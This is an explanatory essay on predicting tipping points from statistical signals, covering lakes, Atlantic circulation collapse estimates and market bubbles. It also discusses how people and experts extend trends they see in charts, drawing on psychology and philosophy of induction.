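A curve fitted to past values gives no warning if a system looks stable until it fails. Phosphorus from farms can build up in a clear lake for decades with little visible effect. Then algae take over within a season or two, and the lake stays green even after farmers cut back on fertilizer. Ecologists and climate scientists use the term "tipping point" for a threshold at which a small change in conditions moves a system from one stable state to another. Reversing the change doesn't restore the old state. Some of these scientists try to foresee tipping points from the fluctuations around the usual state, which can change while the average stays much the same.

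### Why recovery slows down

Near a tipping point, the forces that restore the usual state weaken, so the system takes longer to recover from a shock. This is critical slowing down. Let x(t) be the system's distance from its usual state, and suppose that a fraction ρ of that distance remains after each step:

x(t+1) = ρx(t) + e(t)

The shocks e(t) are independent and have variance σ². As long as conditions stay the same, x has the same variance V at every step. The new shock is independent of x(t), so V = ρ²V + σ², which gives

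V = σ²/(1 − ρ²)

The autocorrelation at one step is ρ. If ρ is 0.5, an eighth of a shock is left after three steps, and the variance is 1.33σ². If ρ rises to 0.9, almost three-quarters is left, and the variance almost quadruples to 5.26σ², although the shocks are no larger.

The autocorrelation between successive observations, ρ, rises mostly late in the approach to a tipping point. In the standard mathematical model, the recovery rate is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to the threshold. A system that starts with ρ = 0.5 has ρ = 0.61 when it is halfway there, and doesn't reach 0.9 until it has covered about 98 percent of the distance. With 100 observations, an estimate of ρ near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.09, so the rise at the halfway point is hard to distinguish from chance.

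### Experiments with water fleas, yeast and lakes

In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued that rising variance and autocorrelation could warn of collapse in very different systems, because the mathematics near a tipping point is much the same in all of them. Experiments soon supported the idea. John Drake and Blaine Griffen gradually cut the food supply of some laboratory populations of water fleas and kept it constant for others. Signs of slowing appeared in the deprived populations up to eight generations before extinction became inevitable. Lei Dai and colleagues grew yeast that must cooperate to digest sugar, so a population below a certain density dies out. As they diluted the yeast more heavily, its population fluctuations became larger and lasted longer.

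Stephen Carpenter's group slowly added largemouth bass to a lake dominated by smaller fish and left a neighboring lake alone. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. In a later experiment, the group fertilized a lake until the indicators crossed limits set in advance, and then stopped. The algae soon declined, while another lake that the group kept fertilizing developed a large bloom.

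These results are strong because the researchers knew what was pushing the system and had something to compare it with. The evidence from natural records is weaker. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), a review, reports that most studies of ecological tipping points rely on models, partly because long, good records are rare. It cites a large analysis of field data in which threshold responses were rarely detectable.

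### Looking only at the systems that collapsed

Many tests of early-warning signals start from a famous collapse, such as the end of a glacial period, and look for signals in the years before it. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) showed that this approach can make the signals seem more reliable than they are.

Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that normally returns to a stable size but dies out if it falls below a threshold. Conditions never changed, so there was no approaching tipping point to detect, but 266 of 1,000 simulated populations still collapsed by chance. They took the 500 observations before each collapse, calculated the variance and autocorrelation in a moving window, and measured how consistently each had risen. Many of the populations that collapsed showed much stronger rises than populations picked regardless of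 whether they collapsed.

This happens because a population that has shrunk usually grows back toward its normal size. It crosses the threshold only after a rapid run of losses with few recoveries in between. Such a run raises the autocorrelation and the variance, even though the population still recovers from a given shock as quickly as before.

Most populations in the same position at the moment of the forecast would have recovered, so the fact that these ones collapsed doesn't show that the signal was right. The populations that recover never enter a collection of famous collapses. A chartist makes the same mistake by studying only the head-and-shoulders patterns that came before crashes. Researchers can't solve the problem by cutting off the final decline, because nobody knows exactly where it began, and cutting too much would also remove a real signal.

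Boettiger and Hastings got better results with a stricter method. They fitted a model of a system nearing a tipping point, and the estimated movement toward the threshold did not differ from zero in any of the 266 cases. They don't claim that this method avoids the bias. Replicated experiments do avoid it, because the researcher counts every population, including those that survive.

### A date for the collapse of the Atlantic circulation

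The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, or AMOC, carries warm, salty surface water north, where it cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. The salt helps the water sink. If rain and meltwater dilute the water and the current weakens, it carries less salt north and may weaken further. In some models, this feedback eventually shuts the circulation down.

Scientists have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) therefore uses sea-surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 as a stand-in. It takes the temperature south of Greenland, where a weaker current should bring less heat, and subtracts twice the global average to remove the effect of global warming. Around 1970, both the variance and the autocorrelation of this record, calculated in 50-year windows,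 rose above their earlier range.

To get a date, they assumed that the circulation was in equilibrium until 1924 and that some outside influence has since been moving it toward a tipping point at a constant pace. The square of the recovery rate should then fall in a straight line and reach zero at the tipping point. Their first method fits this line and extends it to zero, which gives 2057. The line is like a chartist's trend line, but drawn through estimates of stability instead of prices. Their preferred method fits the whole model directly to the monthly data and gives 2065, with a 95 percent range of 2037–2109.

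Both methods originally gave a date of 2057. *Author Correction* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2025) reports that a coding error had shifted the second estimate by eight years. The original range of 2025–2095 still appears, for example, in an AI-written report in *InternAgent-1.5* (2026).

The result depends much more on how the data are adjusted for global warming:

| Global average subtracted | Estimated collapse | 95 percent range |
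|---|---|---|
| Once | 2123 | 2075–2288 |
| Twice | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
| Three times | 2068 | 2037–2101 |

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen preferred a factor of two because it best matched more direct estimates of the current for 1957–2004. They calculated the ranges by simulating 1,000 records from the fitted model and estimating the date again from each. The ranges therefore account for random variation in the data but assume that the model and the adjustment are right. They acknowledge that the true uncertainty is larger if other mechanisms are at work, and that the collapse might be only partial.

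The signal behind the date is also small. In the fit that gave 2057, the month-to-month autocorrelation rises from about 0.77 in 1924 to 0.84 in 1995, the middle of the last window, and the variance rises by a little under half. Anything else that raised the variance this much could also produce a date.

### From 2050 to never

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested the method on 10,000 artificial series from a system that has no tipping point. The series had a downward trend, and successive shocks became increasingly correlated over time. The method predicted a collapse date every time. It assumes that a tipping point exists, so it can't show that a system has none.

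Ben-Yami and colleagues then applied the method to other versions of the real data. Replacing one temperature data set with another, while keeping the same measure of the circulation, moved the estimated collapse from the 2000s to the 3000s. When they also changed the measure, some dates fell after the year 4700. A third data set comes in 200 versions that reflect its uncertainty, and for some measures almost a quarter of the versions gave no collapse. Allowing for these uncertainties, they put the range of collapse dates at 2050 to infinity.

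Part of the problem is how compilers fill gaps in the data. Few ships measured the ocean in the nineteenth century, and HadISST, the data set that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used, fills the missing areas with values close to the average. This reduces the variance in the early years, so the variance seems to rise as measurements become more plentiful. Of the data sets that Ben-Yami and colleagues compared, only HadISST showed a rise in variance over the whole period.

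A model can fit data well and still predict a collapse too early. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen showed that their model fits the record well, but it fit data from a slightly more realistic model of the circulation about equally well, and the collapse dates it gave for that data were too early.

Niklas Boers, one of Ben-Yami's co-authors, had reported warning signals for the AMOC in 2021, and the team did not reject them. The team argues that measures of the recovery rate still show a significant loss of stability after allowing for uncertainty in the data. This is a more modest claim than a prediction of when the AMOC will collapse, because a system can become less stable without ever collapsing.

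### Slowing without tipping, and tipping without slowing

Even real slowing doesn't necessarily mean a tipping point is near. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, ran a simple model of the AMOC with a strong salt feedback and again with a weak one. As they added fresh water, the circulation collapsed with the strong feedback, but with the weak one it declined smoothly and could recover. Variance and autocorrelation rose significantly in both cases.

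The way data are collected or averaged can also create false signals from pure noise. In one example, the variance rose and the autocorrelation fell as the number of measurements grew over time. In a second, averaging over a growing number of records had the opposite effect. In a third, an instrument that recorded only values above a certain level made both rise. An analyst who finds both rising can therefore rule out some errors of this kind, but not all.

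The opposite error is possible if conditions change quickly. In *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) raised carbon dioxide in a climate model by 0.5 parts per million a year, far more slowly than it is rising now. The AMOC remained stable up to 5.5 °C of warming. With faster increases, it collapsed at about 2 °C. If the speed of change matters this much, there is no fixed threshold for an indicator to measure the distance to. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) reports that, in a simple model of such speed-driven collapses, the usual indicators also tended to warn of a collapse in runs where none occurred.

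Lohmann (2026) adds in *Predicting tipping points* that when conditions change at a realistic pace, variance may rise clearly only after the system has passed the point of no return. He also notes that in several models the strength of the AMOC itself shows no warning sign before it collapses. Researchers who search simulations for regions where variability rises before a collapse find about as many where it falls. Reporting only the regions where it rises is data snooping.

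Scientists disagree on whether the real circulation has a tipping point within reach. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's finding, made with less confidence than before, that no latest-generation model shows an abrupt collapse this century. In the model that Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt*, the circulation weakened almost in proportion to warming of up to 10 °C and recovered promptly when the planet cooled.

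*Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) makes the best case for concern. It reports slowing in the eastern part of the ocean south of Greenland, in both observations and models, and finds that this slowing agrees with a physical measure of how the current moves fresh water. But the models show a signal as strong as the observed one only with more warming than the Paris Agreement allows. The paper concludes that the models make the circulation too stable, but the same mismatch would appear if changes in the data had exaggerated the observed signal.

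### Sornette's model of bubbles

Market forecasters also have a theory of collapse, which the physicist Didier Sornette proposed with Anders Johansen and Olivier Ledoit in the late 1990s. In their theory, traders in a bubble increasingly imitate one another, which makes a crash more and more likely. Investors will hold the shares only if the price rises fast enough to compensate them for the risk. If the chance of a crash in the next week doubles, the weekly gain has to double too.

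In the model, the chance of a crash rises ever faster toward a critical time T, when the bubble is most likely to end. The price p then follows

ln p(t) = A − B(T − t)^m [1 + C cos(ω ln(T − t) + φ)]

with m between 0 and 1. If m is 0.5 and we ignore the cosine, a price that rises 1 percent a week 16 weeks before T will rise 2 percent a week at 4 weeks and 4 percent at 1 week. The cosine adds waves that get shorter by a constant ratio, which is why the model is called log-periodic. With ω = 9, the ratio is about 2, so the peaks might come 16, 8, 4 and 2 weeks before T. A forecaster fits the curve to past prices and reads off T.

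The formula has seven adjustable numbers, so it can follow many price histories closely. Because the chance of a crash can't be negative, the theory implies that the underlying price should never fall before the crash, but a fitted wave can easily slope downward. In 2006 George Chang and James Feigenbaum examined share prices before the crash of October 1987 and found that they contained almost no information about the frequency of the waves. David Brée and Nathan Joseph later fitted the model to prices before 11 crashes in Hong Kong. Only seven of these fits produced numbers within the ranges that Johansen and Sornette had given as typical of bubbles.

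Sornette's public forecasts have had mixed results. In 2002 he and Wei-Xing Zhou predicted that the S&P 500 would rally briefly and then fall severely until the first half of 2004. The index rose 26 percent in 2003. In July 2009 his group gave July 17–27 as the likely end of a bubble in Shanghai shares. The market peaked on August 4 and lost more than a fifth of its value by the end of the month.

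A few well-known forecasts can't establish a success rate, and Sornette's group designed a better test. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2009), the group kept its forecasts for three assets secret but published a checksum of each forecast document, a short code that would expose any later change. It added a fourth forecast in December and promised to report failures as well as successes. Two more rounds followed under the same title in 2010. The second round identified seven bubbles and gave likely end dates for four, and the third identified 27 and gave dates for 25.

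This rules out choosing the successful forecasts afterwards. Scoring them also requires knowing how often a guess would succeed, which still had to be worked out, according to the first release. If each of the 25 windows covered a third of a six-month period, and a random window had a one in three chance of containing the peak, luck would produce about eight successes, and 13 would be needed for significance at the 5 percent level. The real threshold would be higher because assets often peak together.

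### Crashes without slowing

If a market crash is a tipping point of the usual kind, prices should recover from shocks more slowly as the crash approaches, a pattern called critical slowing down. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, looked for it in three American and two European share indexes, including the Dow and the S&P 500. They found none before market meltdowns, but suggest rising variability could signal danger.

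The formula for V shows that variability can rise without slowing, because if ρ stays the same and the shocks grow, the variance grows in proportion to σ². A market can become more turbulent because the news is worse or investors have borrowed more, even if it recovers from each shock as quickly as before. Turbulence may still be a useful warning of risk, but most turbulent periods pass without a crash. *Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets* proposes another precursor. Each new candidate increases the chance that one will fit past crashes by luck.

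### What separates a sound indicator from a chart signal

Critical slowing down has an advantage over the head-and-shoulders pattern because it follows from a stated mechanism. The theory predicts what should change and in which direction, so the indicator can fail a test, as it did for share indexes. But the mechanism has to apply to the system in question, and a derivation alone doesn't show how often the indicator is wrong.

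Suppose an indicator detects 80 percent of the systems that are nearing a tipping point and gives a false alarm for 20 percent of the others. If 10 systems in 100 are nearing one, the indicator gives 8 true alarms and 18 false ones, so only 31 percent of the alarms are correct. If 50 in 100 are, 80 percent are correct. Vanessa Skiba, one of Rietkerk's co-authors, recommends a calculation of this kind in a statement from AWI, a German polar research institute. The calculation requires the detection rate, the false alarm rate and the share of systems nearing a tipping point, and nobody knows any of these with confidence for the AMOC.

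The best way to find them is to keep a record of forecasts made in advance. Experimenters can repeat a lake or yeast experiment, and new market bubbles form every few years. The modern AMOC has never collapsed, so Lohmann calls its collapse a "zero-shot" prediction problem, with no past cases to test the method on. He recommends using realistic models to work out which quantity should slow down, checking that this agrees with the physics, and only then looking for the slowdown in observations.

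Some researchers have begun to look for physical signs that the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) is approaching collapse. van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, derived an indicator from the fresh water that the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic. van Westen and Dijkstra (2026), in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, found that the Gulf Stream in their simulation jumped 219 kilometers north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. Both signs have a clearer physical meaning than a rise in variance. But each came from a simulated collapse in a single model, which provides little evidence of how often the same sign would appear without a collapse.

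Statistical indicators may also need far more data than anyone has. In the climate model tested in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014), the indicators gave up to 250 years' warning, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. In June 2026, 61 experts met to discuss the circulation. According to the workshop report, *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026), they broadly agreed that it will weaken as the planet warms, but that statistical warning signals are "not yet fit for purpose in real-world application". Because the indicators are unreliable, the absence of a warning isn't evidence that the circulation is safe.

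## How people extend the charts they are shown

People usually look at a chart before they test the data statistically, and often they never test it. What they see depends partly on the data and partly on what they already believe about the subject. Psychologists can separate these two influences by showing people the same data under different labels.

### Temperatures presented as share prices

For *Popular Consensus* (2011), the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky showed 200 people a graph of land temperatures from 1880 to 2009 and told them it was either global temperature or the price of an invented share. They marked the values they expected next in three empty columns.

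People expected a further rise under both labels, whatever their views on climate change. Some public figures were saying at the time that warming had stopped in 1998, but people still forecast a rise after seeing the eleven later years on the graph.

Lewandowsky, Risbey and Oreskes (2016), in *The “Pause” in Global Warming*, also report that people made much the same forecasts under both labels. If 100 people saw each label, the experiment had about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, so the label probably had no large effect.

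Perhaps it should have had some effect. A share price can wander for decades and appear to have a trend, while the global temperature returns to its underlying course after departing from it. Since shares rise on average, a rise may be the best single forecast in both cases, but a careful reader would be less sure of it for the share. The published results cover people's forecasts but not their confidence in them, so they don't show whether anyone made this distinction.

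### The "pause" presented as farm output

Lewandowsky, Risbey and Oreskes then tested 25 people with at least a master's degree in economics or a related subject. The economists saw global temperatures up to 2010 under the label "world agricultural output", along with a claim by a "Mr. X" that growth in output had stopped in 1998. The claim was adapted from what Bob Carter, an Australian critic of climate science, had said about warming. The economists rated six statements about the claim from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

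| Statement about the claim | Agreed, out of 25 | Average rating (3.5 is neutral) |
|---|---|---|
| The data confirm it | 9 | 2.84 |
| The data contradict it | 17 | 4.12 |
| It is misleading | 19 | 4.28 |
| It is ill-informed | 19 | 4.04 |
| It is fraudulent, unless Mr. X is incompetent | 16 | 3.84 |
| It fits the data in a narrow sense, but they don't show that growth has ended | 13 | 3.60 |

The first four averages differ significantly from neutral, and the last two don't. Most of the economists rejected the claim, but more than a third thought the data confirmed it. Because so few economists took part, the share of similar economists who would see a contradiction could be anywhere from about 48 to 83 percent.

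The disguise may also have influenced the answers, since most economists know that world farm output has grown for decades, and some may have rejected the claim without looking closely at the graph. The instructions also introduced Mr. X as a critic of conventional economics, which probably made the economists less inclined to agree with him.

In 2009 the Associated Press had tried something similar with a few statisticians, who didn't know what the data represented. They saw no decline in the trend either, and objected to how the trend's critics had picked their dates.

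### Six climate claims in disguise

In 2016 Lewandowsky, Tim Ballard, Klaus Oberauer and Rasmus Benestad published a larger test with 22 economists and 30 statisticians. They chose six claims by people who reject mainstream climate science and wrote a mainstream interpretation of the same data for each. Skeptical Science's *Climate denial arguments fail a blind test* lists some of the original claims, including that sea level did not rise from 2003 to 2011 and that cool weather in the United States, China and Russia in 2009 was evidence about global warming.

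The researchers then turned both versions into statements about economics or population. *Economists and statisticians reject contrarian claims about the climate*, Lewandowsky's summary on Shaping Tomorrow's World, gives the example of the world's glaciers, most of which are shrinking. The experts saw the glacier data presented as changes in rural populations.

Including the mainstream versions improves on the farm-output test, because an expert who distrusts every bold statement would mark down both versions. The researchers combined each expert's ratings of a statement into a score, positive for endorsement and negative for rejection. The mainstream versions scored much higher (F(1,50) = 96.24, where about 4 is significant at the 5 percent level). With two versions, F is the square of the t statistic, so the difference was 9.8 standard errors from zero.

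Other economists and statisticians would therefore very probably judge these six pairs of statements the same way. The result is weaker evidence about other claims, because six is a small sample and the researchers chose the pairs. They acknowledge these limits and the small number of experts. They tested no exaggerated claims from the other side, such as predictions of an ice-free Arctic summer before 2020, so nobody knows whether the experts would have rejected those as firmly.

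### A recovery in ice or in trade

The experts were more tolerant of a claim that ice had recovered when it was presented as a claim about a trade surplus. After 2007, people often claimed that Arctic sea ice had recovered. The ice averaged 4.3 million square kilometers in September 2007, a record low at the time, and by September 2009 the average had risen to 5.3 million. But a record low in a declining series usually reflects both the decline and an unusually low year, so the next few values are likely to be higher even if the decline continues at the same rate.

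A trade surplus that shrinks for decades and then grows for two years may really have changed direction. A cheaper currency or a new trade agreement could have caused the change, so economists have good reason to watch changes over a year or two. Lewandowsky's explanation is that translating the claims into economics removes the physics, which makes the emphasis on long-term trends seem less necessary.

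If so, the experts' leniency may not have been a mistake. The disguise removed the political loyalties that might bias an expert, but also the knowledge of what produces the data. A blind test can show that people reject a claim for reasons other than politics, but not whether they would judge it better or worse if they understood the subject.

### Streaks and small samples

People extend trends too readily partly because they misjudge what chance looks like. In 1971 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a "belief in the law of small numbers", the expectation that even a short sample will resemble the population it comes from. People who hold it expect ten tosses of a fair coin to give about five heads, well mixed with the tails. Sequences that people consider random typically switch between heads and tails about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for real tosses. Twenty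 tosses contain a run of at least five identical results about 46 percent of the time.

The belief that random sequences reverse more often than they do can lead to opposite forecasts. After five heads from a coin they trust, many people think tails is due, which is the gambler's fallacy. If they don't know what produces a sequence, they may instead decide that a streak can't be random and expect it to continue. Suppose a trader thinks a share with no trend should change direction on 60 percent of days. Five moves in the same direction require four repeats, which the trader believes have a probability of 0.4⁴, or 2.6 percent. If the moves are random, the true probability is 0.5⁴, or 6.3 percent. The trader therefore treats the streak as about 2.4 times as strong evidence of a trend as it is.

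Basketball fans who believe in a "hot hand" expect a player who has just scored several times to score again. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Tversky found no sign of it in shooting records and concluded it was an illusion. Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo later discovered an error in the method. They showed that in a short random sequence, the success rate on attempts right after a success is lower, on average, than the overall success rate.

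Three coin tosses are enough to show this. Of the eight possible sequences, two have no toss after a head. In the other six, the share of heads among the tosses that follow a head is 1, ½, 0, 0, 1 and 0. The average is 5/12, not ½, because three heads in a row contain two heads that follow a head but count as only one sequence. For a player who makes half of 100 shots, the same effect lowers the expected success rate after three hits to about 46 percent. Players who do equally well after hits and misses are therefore doing better after hits than chance predicts. The hot hand seems to be real, although fans may still exaggerate it.

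Zielonka, Białaszek and colleagues (2020), in *Don't fight the tape!*, accept this correction but still think that people are too quick to see trends. They suggest that this tendency evolved because missing a real pattern, such as a predator's habits, harmed our ancestors more than imagining a false one. Many natural series also rarely change direction. Days, for example, get longer for half the year and shorter for the other half. This explanation is plausible, but their research doesn't test it.

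### Why forecasts flatten a trend

When people extend a trend by hand, they usually make it less steep, a habit known as trend damping. Lewandowsky's volunteers expected temperatures to rise, but by less than they would if the long-term trend continued in a straight line. Lewandowsky, Risbey and Oreskes ran their test with economists partly because they wondered whether trend damping might make people too ready to see a slowdown in warming.

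Harvey and Reimers (2013) found in *Trend Damping* that people made shallow trends steeper. They therefore rejected the idea that trend damping comes from starting at the latest value and not moving far enough away from it, which could never make a trend steeper. Forecasts also depended on the other series that people saw in the same session, as if they were adjusting toward an average. But when each person saw only one series, their forecasts were still too shallow for steep trends and, to a lesser degree, too steep for shallow ones.

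Harvey and Reimers conclude that people have adapted to the rates of growth and decay they usually encounter, and pull unusual trends toward those rates. This can be sensible, since damping a trend improved forecasts in Makridakis's competitions, where most of the series came from business and economics. The habit becomes a mistake if the process behind the data is unusually steady.

The way data are presented also affects people's forecasts. Reimers and Harvey, in *Bars, lines and points*, found that people forecast lower values from a bar chart than from a line or a set of points showing the same data. *Adaptive Anchoring Model* reports that people who see the values one at a time base their forecasts on more recent values than people who see the whole series at once. This may help explain why Lewandowsky's volunteers, with 130 years of temperatures in front of them, paid little attention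 to the last decade, while investors, who experience the market day by day, react strongly to the last few months.

People extend trends even in a series of forecasts. In an example in *Forecasting forecasts*, the estimated chance of an El Niño has just fallen to 48 percent, and someone who sees a trend will expect next month's estimate to be lower still. But if the forecasters expected to say 40 percent next month, they should say 40 percent now. Price changes in an efficient market are hard to predict for the same reason. Extending the forecasts makes sense only if the forecasters are slow to revise their estimates.

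### What investors expect after a rise

Werner De Bondt collected nearly 38,000 forecasts of share prices and exchange rates for *Betting on trends* (1993). Non-experts expected past trends to continue, but they hedged by allowing more room for error in the opposite direction. After a rise, someone might predict that a share at 100 would reach 105 but give a likely range of 88 to 112, which extends further below the forecast than above it. After a fall, the range extended further above the forecast, so the risk people saw in a share depended on its recent price movement.

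Greenwood and Shleifer (2014), in *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns*, compared six American surveys, using data from 1963 to 2011. The respondents included private investors, chief financial officers and writers of investment newsletters. In most of the surveys, people expected higher returns when the market had recently risen. On average, a return's influence fell by about half with each quarter that passed, so a return from a year earlier had about a tenth of the influence of the latest.

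The polling company Gallup asked investors how optimistic they were about the next twelve months. Greenwood and Shleifer converted the answers into expected returns, using surveys in which Gallup had also asked for a percentage. The expected return was highest in January 2000, at 14.3 percent, and lowest in February 2009, at 3.9 percent. The S&P 500 fell 39 percent in the three years after January 2000 and rose 86 percent in the three years after February 2009.

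These were the two most extreme months, so they exaggerate the pattern. If the investors' expectations had been accurate, each additional point of expected return would have come with about one more point of actual return over the next year. In the Gallup data, it came with about 2 points less, with a standard error of about 1.4. That is significantly different from an accurate forecast (p = 0.04), but not from no relation.

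In Gallup's data, each extra point of expected return went with an actual return 7.5 points lower over three years, 4.9 standard errors from zero after the usual correction for overlapping periods. But the data cover only about five separate three-year periods, far too few for that correction to be reliable. The newsletters are better evidence because they cover about 15 such periods, and they show a return 5.3 points lower, 3.2 standard errors from zero. Three other surveys showed no significant relation over three years. The evidence that investors' optimism failed to predict higher returns is therefore stronger than the evidence that it predicted lower ones.

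Many economists distrust surveys of this kind, and some suggest that people unconsciously adjust their answers for risk. Greenwood and Shleifer reply that fully adjusted answers would equal the interest rate on a safe investment. Adam, Matveev and Nagel later tested explanations of this type and rejected them. Investors also seem to act on their answers, since more money flowed into share funds when the surveys were optimistic. Companies sold some of the shares these investors bought, and the number of firms going public had a correlation of 0.60 with optimism in the Gallup survey.

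The same habit appears over much shorter periods. *Extrapolative beliefs in the cross section* describes online contests in which people ranked ten shares by how well they expected them to do, usually over the next week. The participants favored recent winners, and those who didn't work in finance did so more strongly. The shares they ranked highest later did worse than the others.

People can stop extrapolating from a chart when they have better information. In an experiment by Huynh, Pouget and colleagues (2024), people saw a risky asset's past returns together with a signal that predicted future returns in some rounds but not in others. They extrapolated from past returns when they thought the signal was useless, but the same people used the signal and stopped extrapolating when they thought it worked. This suggests that many investors follow the chart because they don't know what else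 to follow, although the choice is rarely so clear in a real market.

### Chart signals that researchers invented

If people judge a chart signal by whether it resembles a trend, they should also believe in signals that no chartist has ever used. Zielonka and colleagues tested this on clients of a Polish investment website who used technical analysis. The 214 who completed the survey read descriptions of 18 events, without charts, and rated what each implied for the Warsaw stock exchange's main index over the next few weeks, from −3 (a large fall) to +3 (a large rise). The researchers reversed the scores for signals of a fall.

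Some of the signals came from real technical analysis, including the head-and-shoulders pattern and a rise through successive resistance levels. Others were invented, such as the index failing for the second time in a row to "test four-fifths" of its latest maximum. The rest described fluctuations that shouldn't suggest either a rise or a fall, such as alternating sessions of high and low trading.

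The investors gave the highest scores to signals that a trend would continue, and the real and invented ones did not differ significantly (p = 0.066). Signals of a reversal scored lower, and signals of fluctuation scored lowest. The invented signals scored slightly higher overall, which the researchers attribute to novelty. Investors who believed in the real continuation signals also tended to believe in the invented ones, with a correlation of 0.47.

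But some of the invented signals were close to real technical analysis. One was a 10 percent rise in a week with increasing turnover, and chartists have long treated heavy trading as confirmation of a rise. Two others mentioned a government crisis, which could reasonably affect share prices. The scale also partly explains the low score for fluctuations. An investor who expects a large move but doesn't know its direction can only answer zero or "I don't know", and opposite answers from different investors cancel out. So the survey is fair evidence that a signal can seem convincing without a tradition behind it, but it doesn't prove that investors will believe anything that resembles a trend.

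### Why agreement among readers is weak evidence

Chartists sometimes defend a pattern by pointing out how many experienced people see it. That would be a good argument if their errors were independent, because averaging many opinions would then remove most of the error. But people who look at the same chart with the same habits tend to make the same mistakes. If n readers are equally accurate and the correlation between any two readers' errors is ρ, the average of their opinions is only as accurate as the average of this many independent readers:

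n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3, a hundred readers give about as much information as 3.3 independent ones, and a million give hardly more. Even these figures are too high if everyone shares a bias, such as expecting chance to produce fewer streaks than it does, because averaging doesn't reduce a shared bias.

Expertise doesn't necessarily make people read charts more independently. NBER's *The Return of Survey Expectations* reports that private investors and chief financial officers tend to become optimistic at the same times. They have all seen the same rise in prices, so their agreement adds little to what the price chart already shows.

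The agreement in the blind tests is more useful, because the experts were comparing a specific claim with the data. An economist who sees that a series has continued to rise since 1998 can fairly reject the claim that it stopped, even without knowing what the series measures. But no matter how many economists expected "world agricultural output" to rise for another thirty years, none of them could have learned from the graph whether it would. That depends on what was driving the rise, which the label had hidden.

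## When a past trend is good evidence

Prices and temperatures have different causes, so similar trends in their charts can be good evidence about the future of one and poor evidence about the future of the other.

### Facts about the subject

The philosopher of science John Norton argues in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* (2024) that facts about the subject justify an inference from past to future, and that the form of the argument alone never does. He calls this the material theory of induction.

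In one of Norton's examples, Marie Curie prepared a few tiny samples of radium chloride. The crystals resembled those of barium chloride, and she concluded that all radium chloride crystallizes that way. Her argument has the form "every sample so far has had this property, so every sample has it". Norton points out in *Author's responses* (2021), a set of replies to critics, that the same form fails for almost any other property of those samples. For instance, they were all tiny and all in Paris. The inference about crystals worked because mineralogists already knew that a substance generally has a characteristic crystal form. It was still risky because some substances have more than one.

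On this view, whether "it has risen for forty years, so it will rise for another ten" is a good argument depends on what has risen. Two years of recovery are stronger evidence of a reversal in a trade surplus than in sea ice, because a new trade agreement can reverse a surplus's decline.

Karl Popper drew a related distinction between laws and trends. The essay *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion* uses it to argue against long-range forecasts of human history, stressing that trends can stop while laws can't. Astronomers can forecast the return of Halley's Comet in 2061 because gravity will still work the same way. Climate forecasts are less certain than that, although the essay puts them in the same class because they rest on the physics of greenhouse gases. A forecast for 2100 also depends on how much people emit and on clouds, which modelers can't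 calculate from basic laws alone. Physics supports a conditional forecast, that if greenhouse gases increase by a given amount, the temperature will rise by an amount within a certain range.

### Four rival theories of share prices

Norton's example of an unsettled case is the stock market, where four approaches have competed for decades. Each rests on a different factual claim.

| Approach | Founding claim | What would count against it |
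|---|---|---|
| Fundamental analysis | A share has an intrinsic value, and its price eventually moves to that value | Prices that stay away from careful estimates of value |
| Technical analysis | Traders' psychology produces patterns whose first part predicts the rest | Patterns that say nothing about later returns |
| Random walk | Successive price changes are independent and have a finite variance | Past changes that predict later ones |
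| Fractal analysis | The same statistical rules govern price changes over days, months and years | Different rules at different time scales |

The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot developed the fractal approach because large price changes are far too common for the simplest random walk. The sum of many small independent changes with a finite variance follows a bell curve, so a change of six standard deviations or more should occur about once in 500 million trading days, or two million years. On October 19, 1987, the Dow fell by 22.6 percent, roughly 20 times its usual daily standard deviation. In the distributions Mandelbrot preferred, when u is large, the chance of a change larger than u is about C/u^α, where C is a constant and α is between 0 and 2. If α is 1.7, a change twice as large is only about three times as rare.

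Mandelbrot still agreed that nobody can usefully predict the direction of prices, so Norton thinks the random walk and fractal approaches have largely merged.

Norton argues that, in principle, enough evidence would eliminate the weaker approaches, because evidence for one approach counts against those that contradict it. In *Stock Market Prediction*, a draft of the same chapter, Norton (2019) compares this process to the fall of a pencil balanced on its tip. If researchers find that price changes are independent in many shares, they have reason to expect the same in shares they haven't tested, provided that similar mechanisms move prices throughout the market. A chart pattern that really worked would start the same process in favor of chart-based prediction. In practice, though, Norton sees little hope that the rivalry will end.

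Norton harshly criticizes chartists' statistics, but he holds their critics to the same standard. Random charts that look like real ones cast doubt on how chartists find their patterns but don't refute the patterns, since a poor method can still reach a true conclusion. He also cites a 2010 study in which players who got immediate feedback quickly learned to tell real price charts from randomized ones, which the investment analysts in the 1978 test could not do. Real prices therefore differ recognizably from randomized ones, but recognizing the difference is much easier than knowing whether the next move is up or down.

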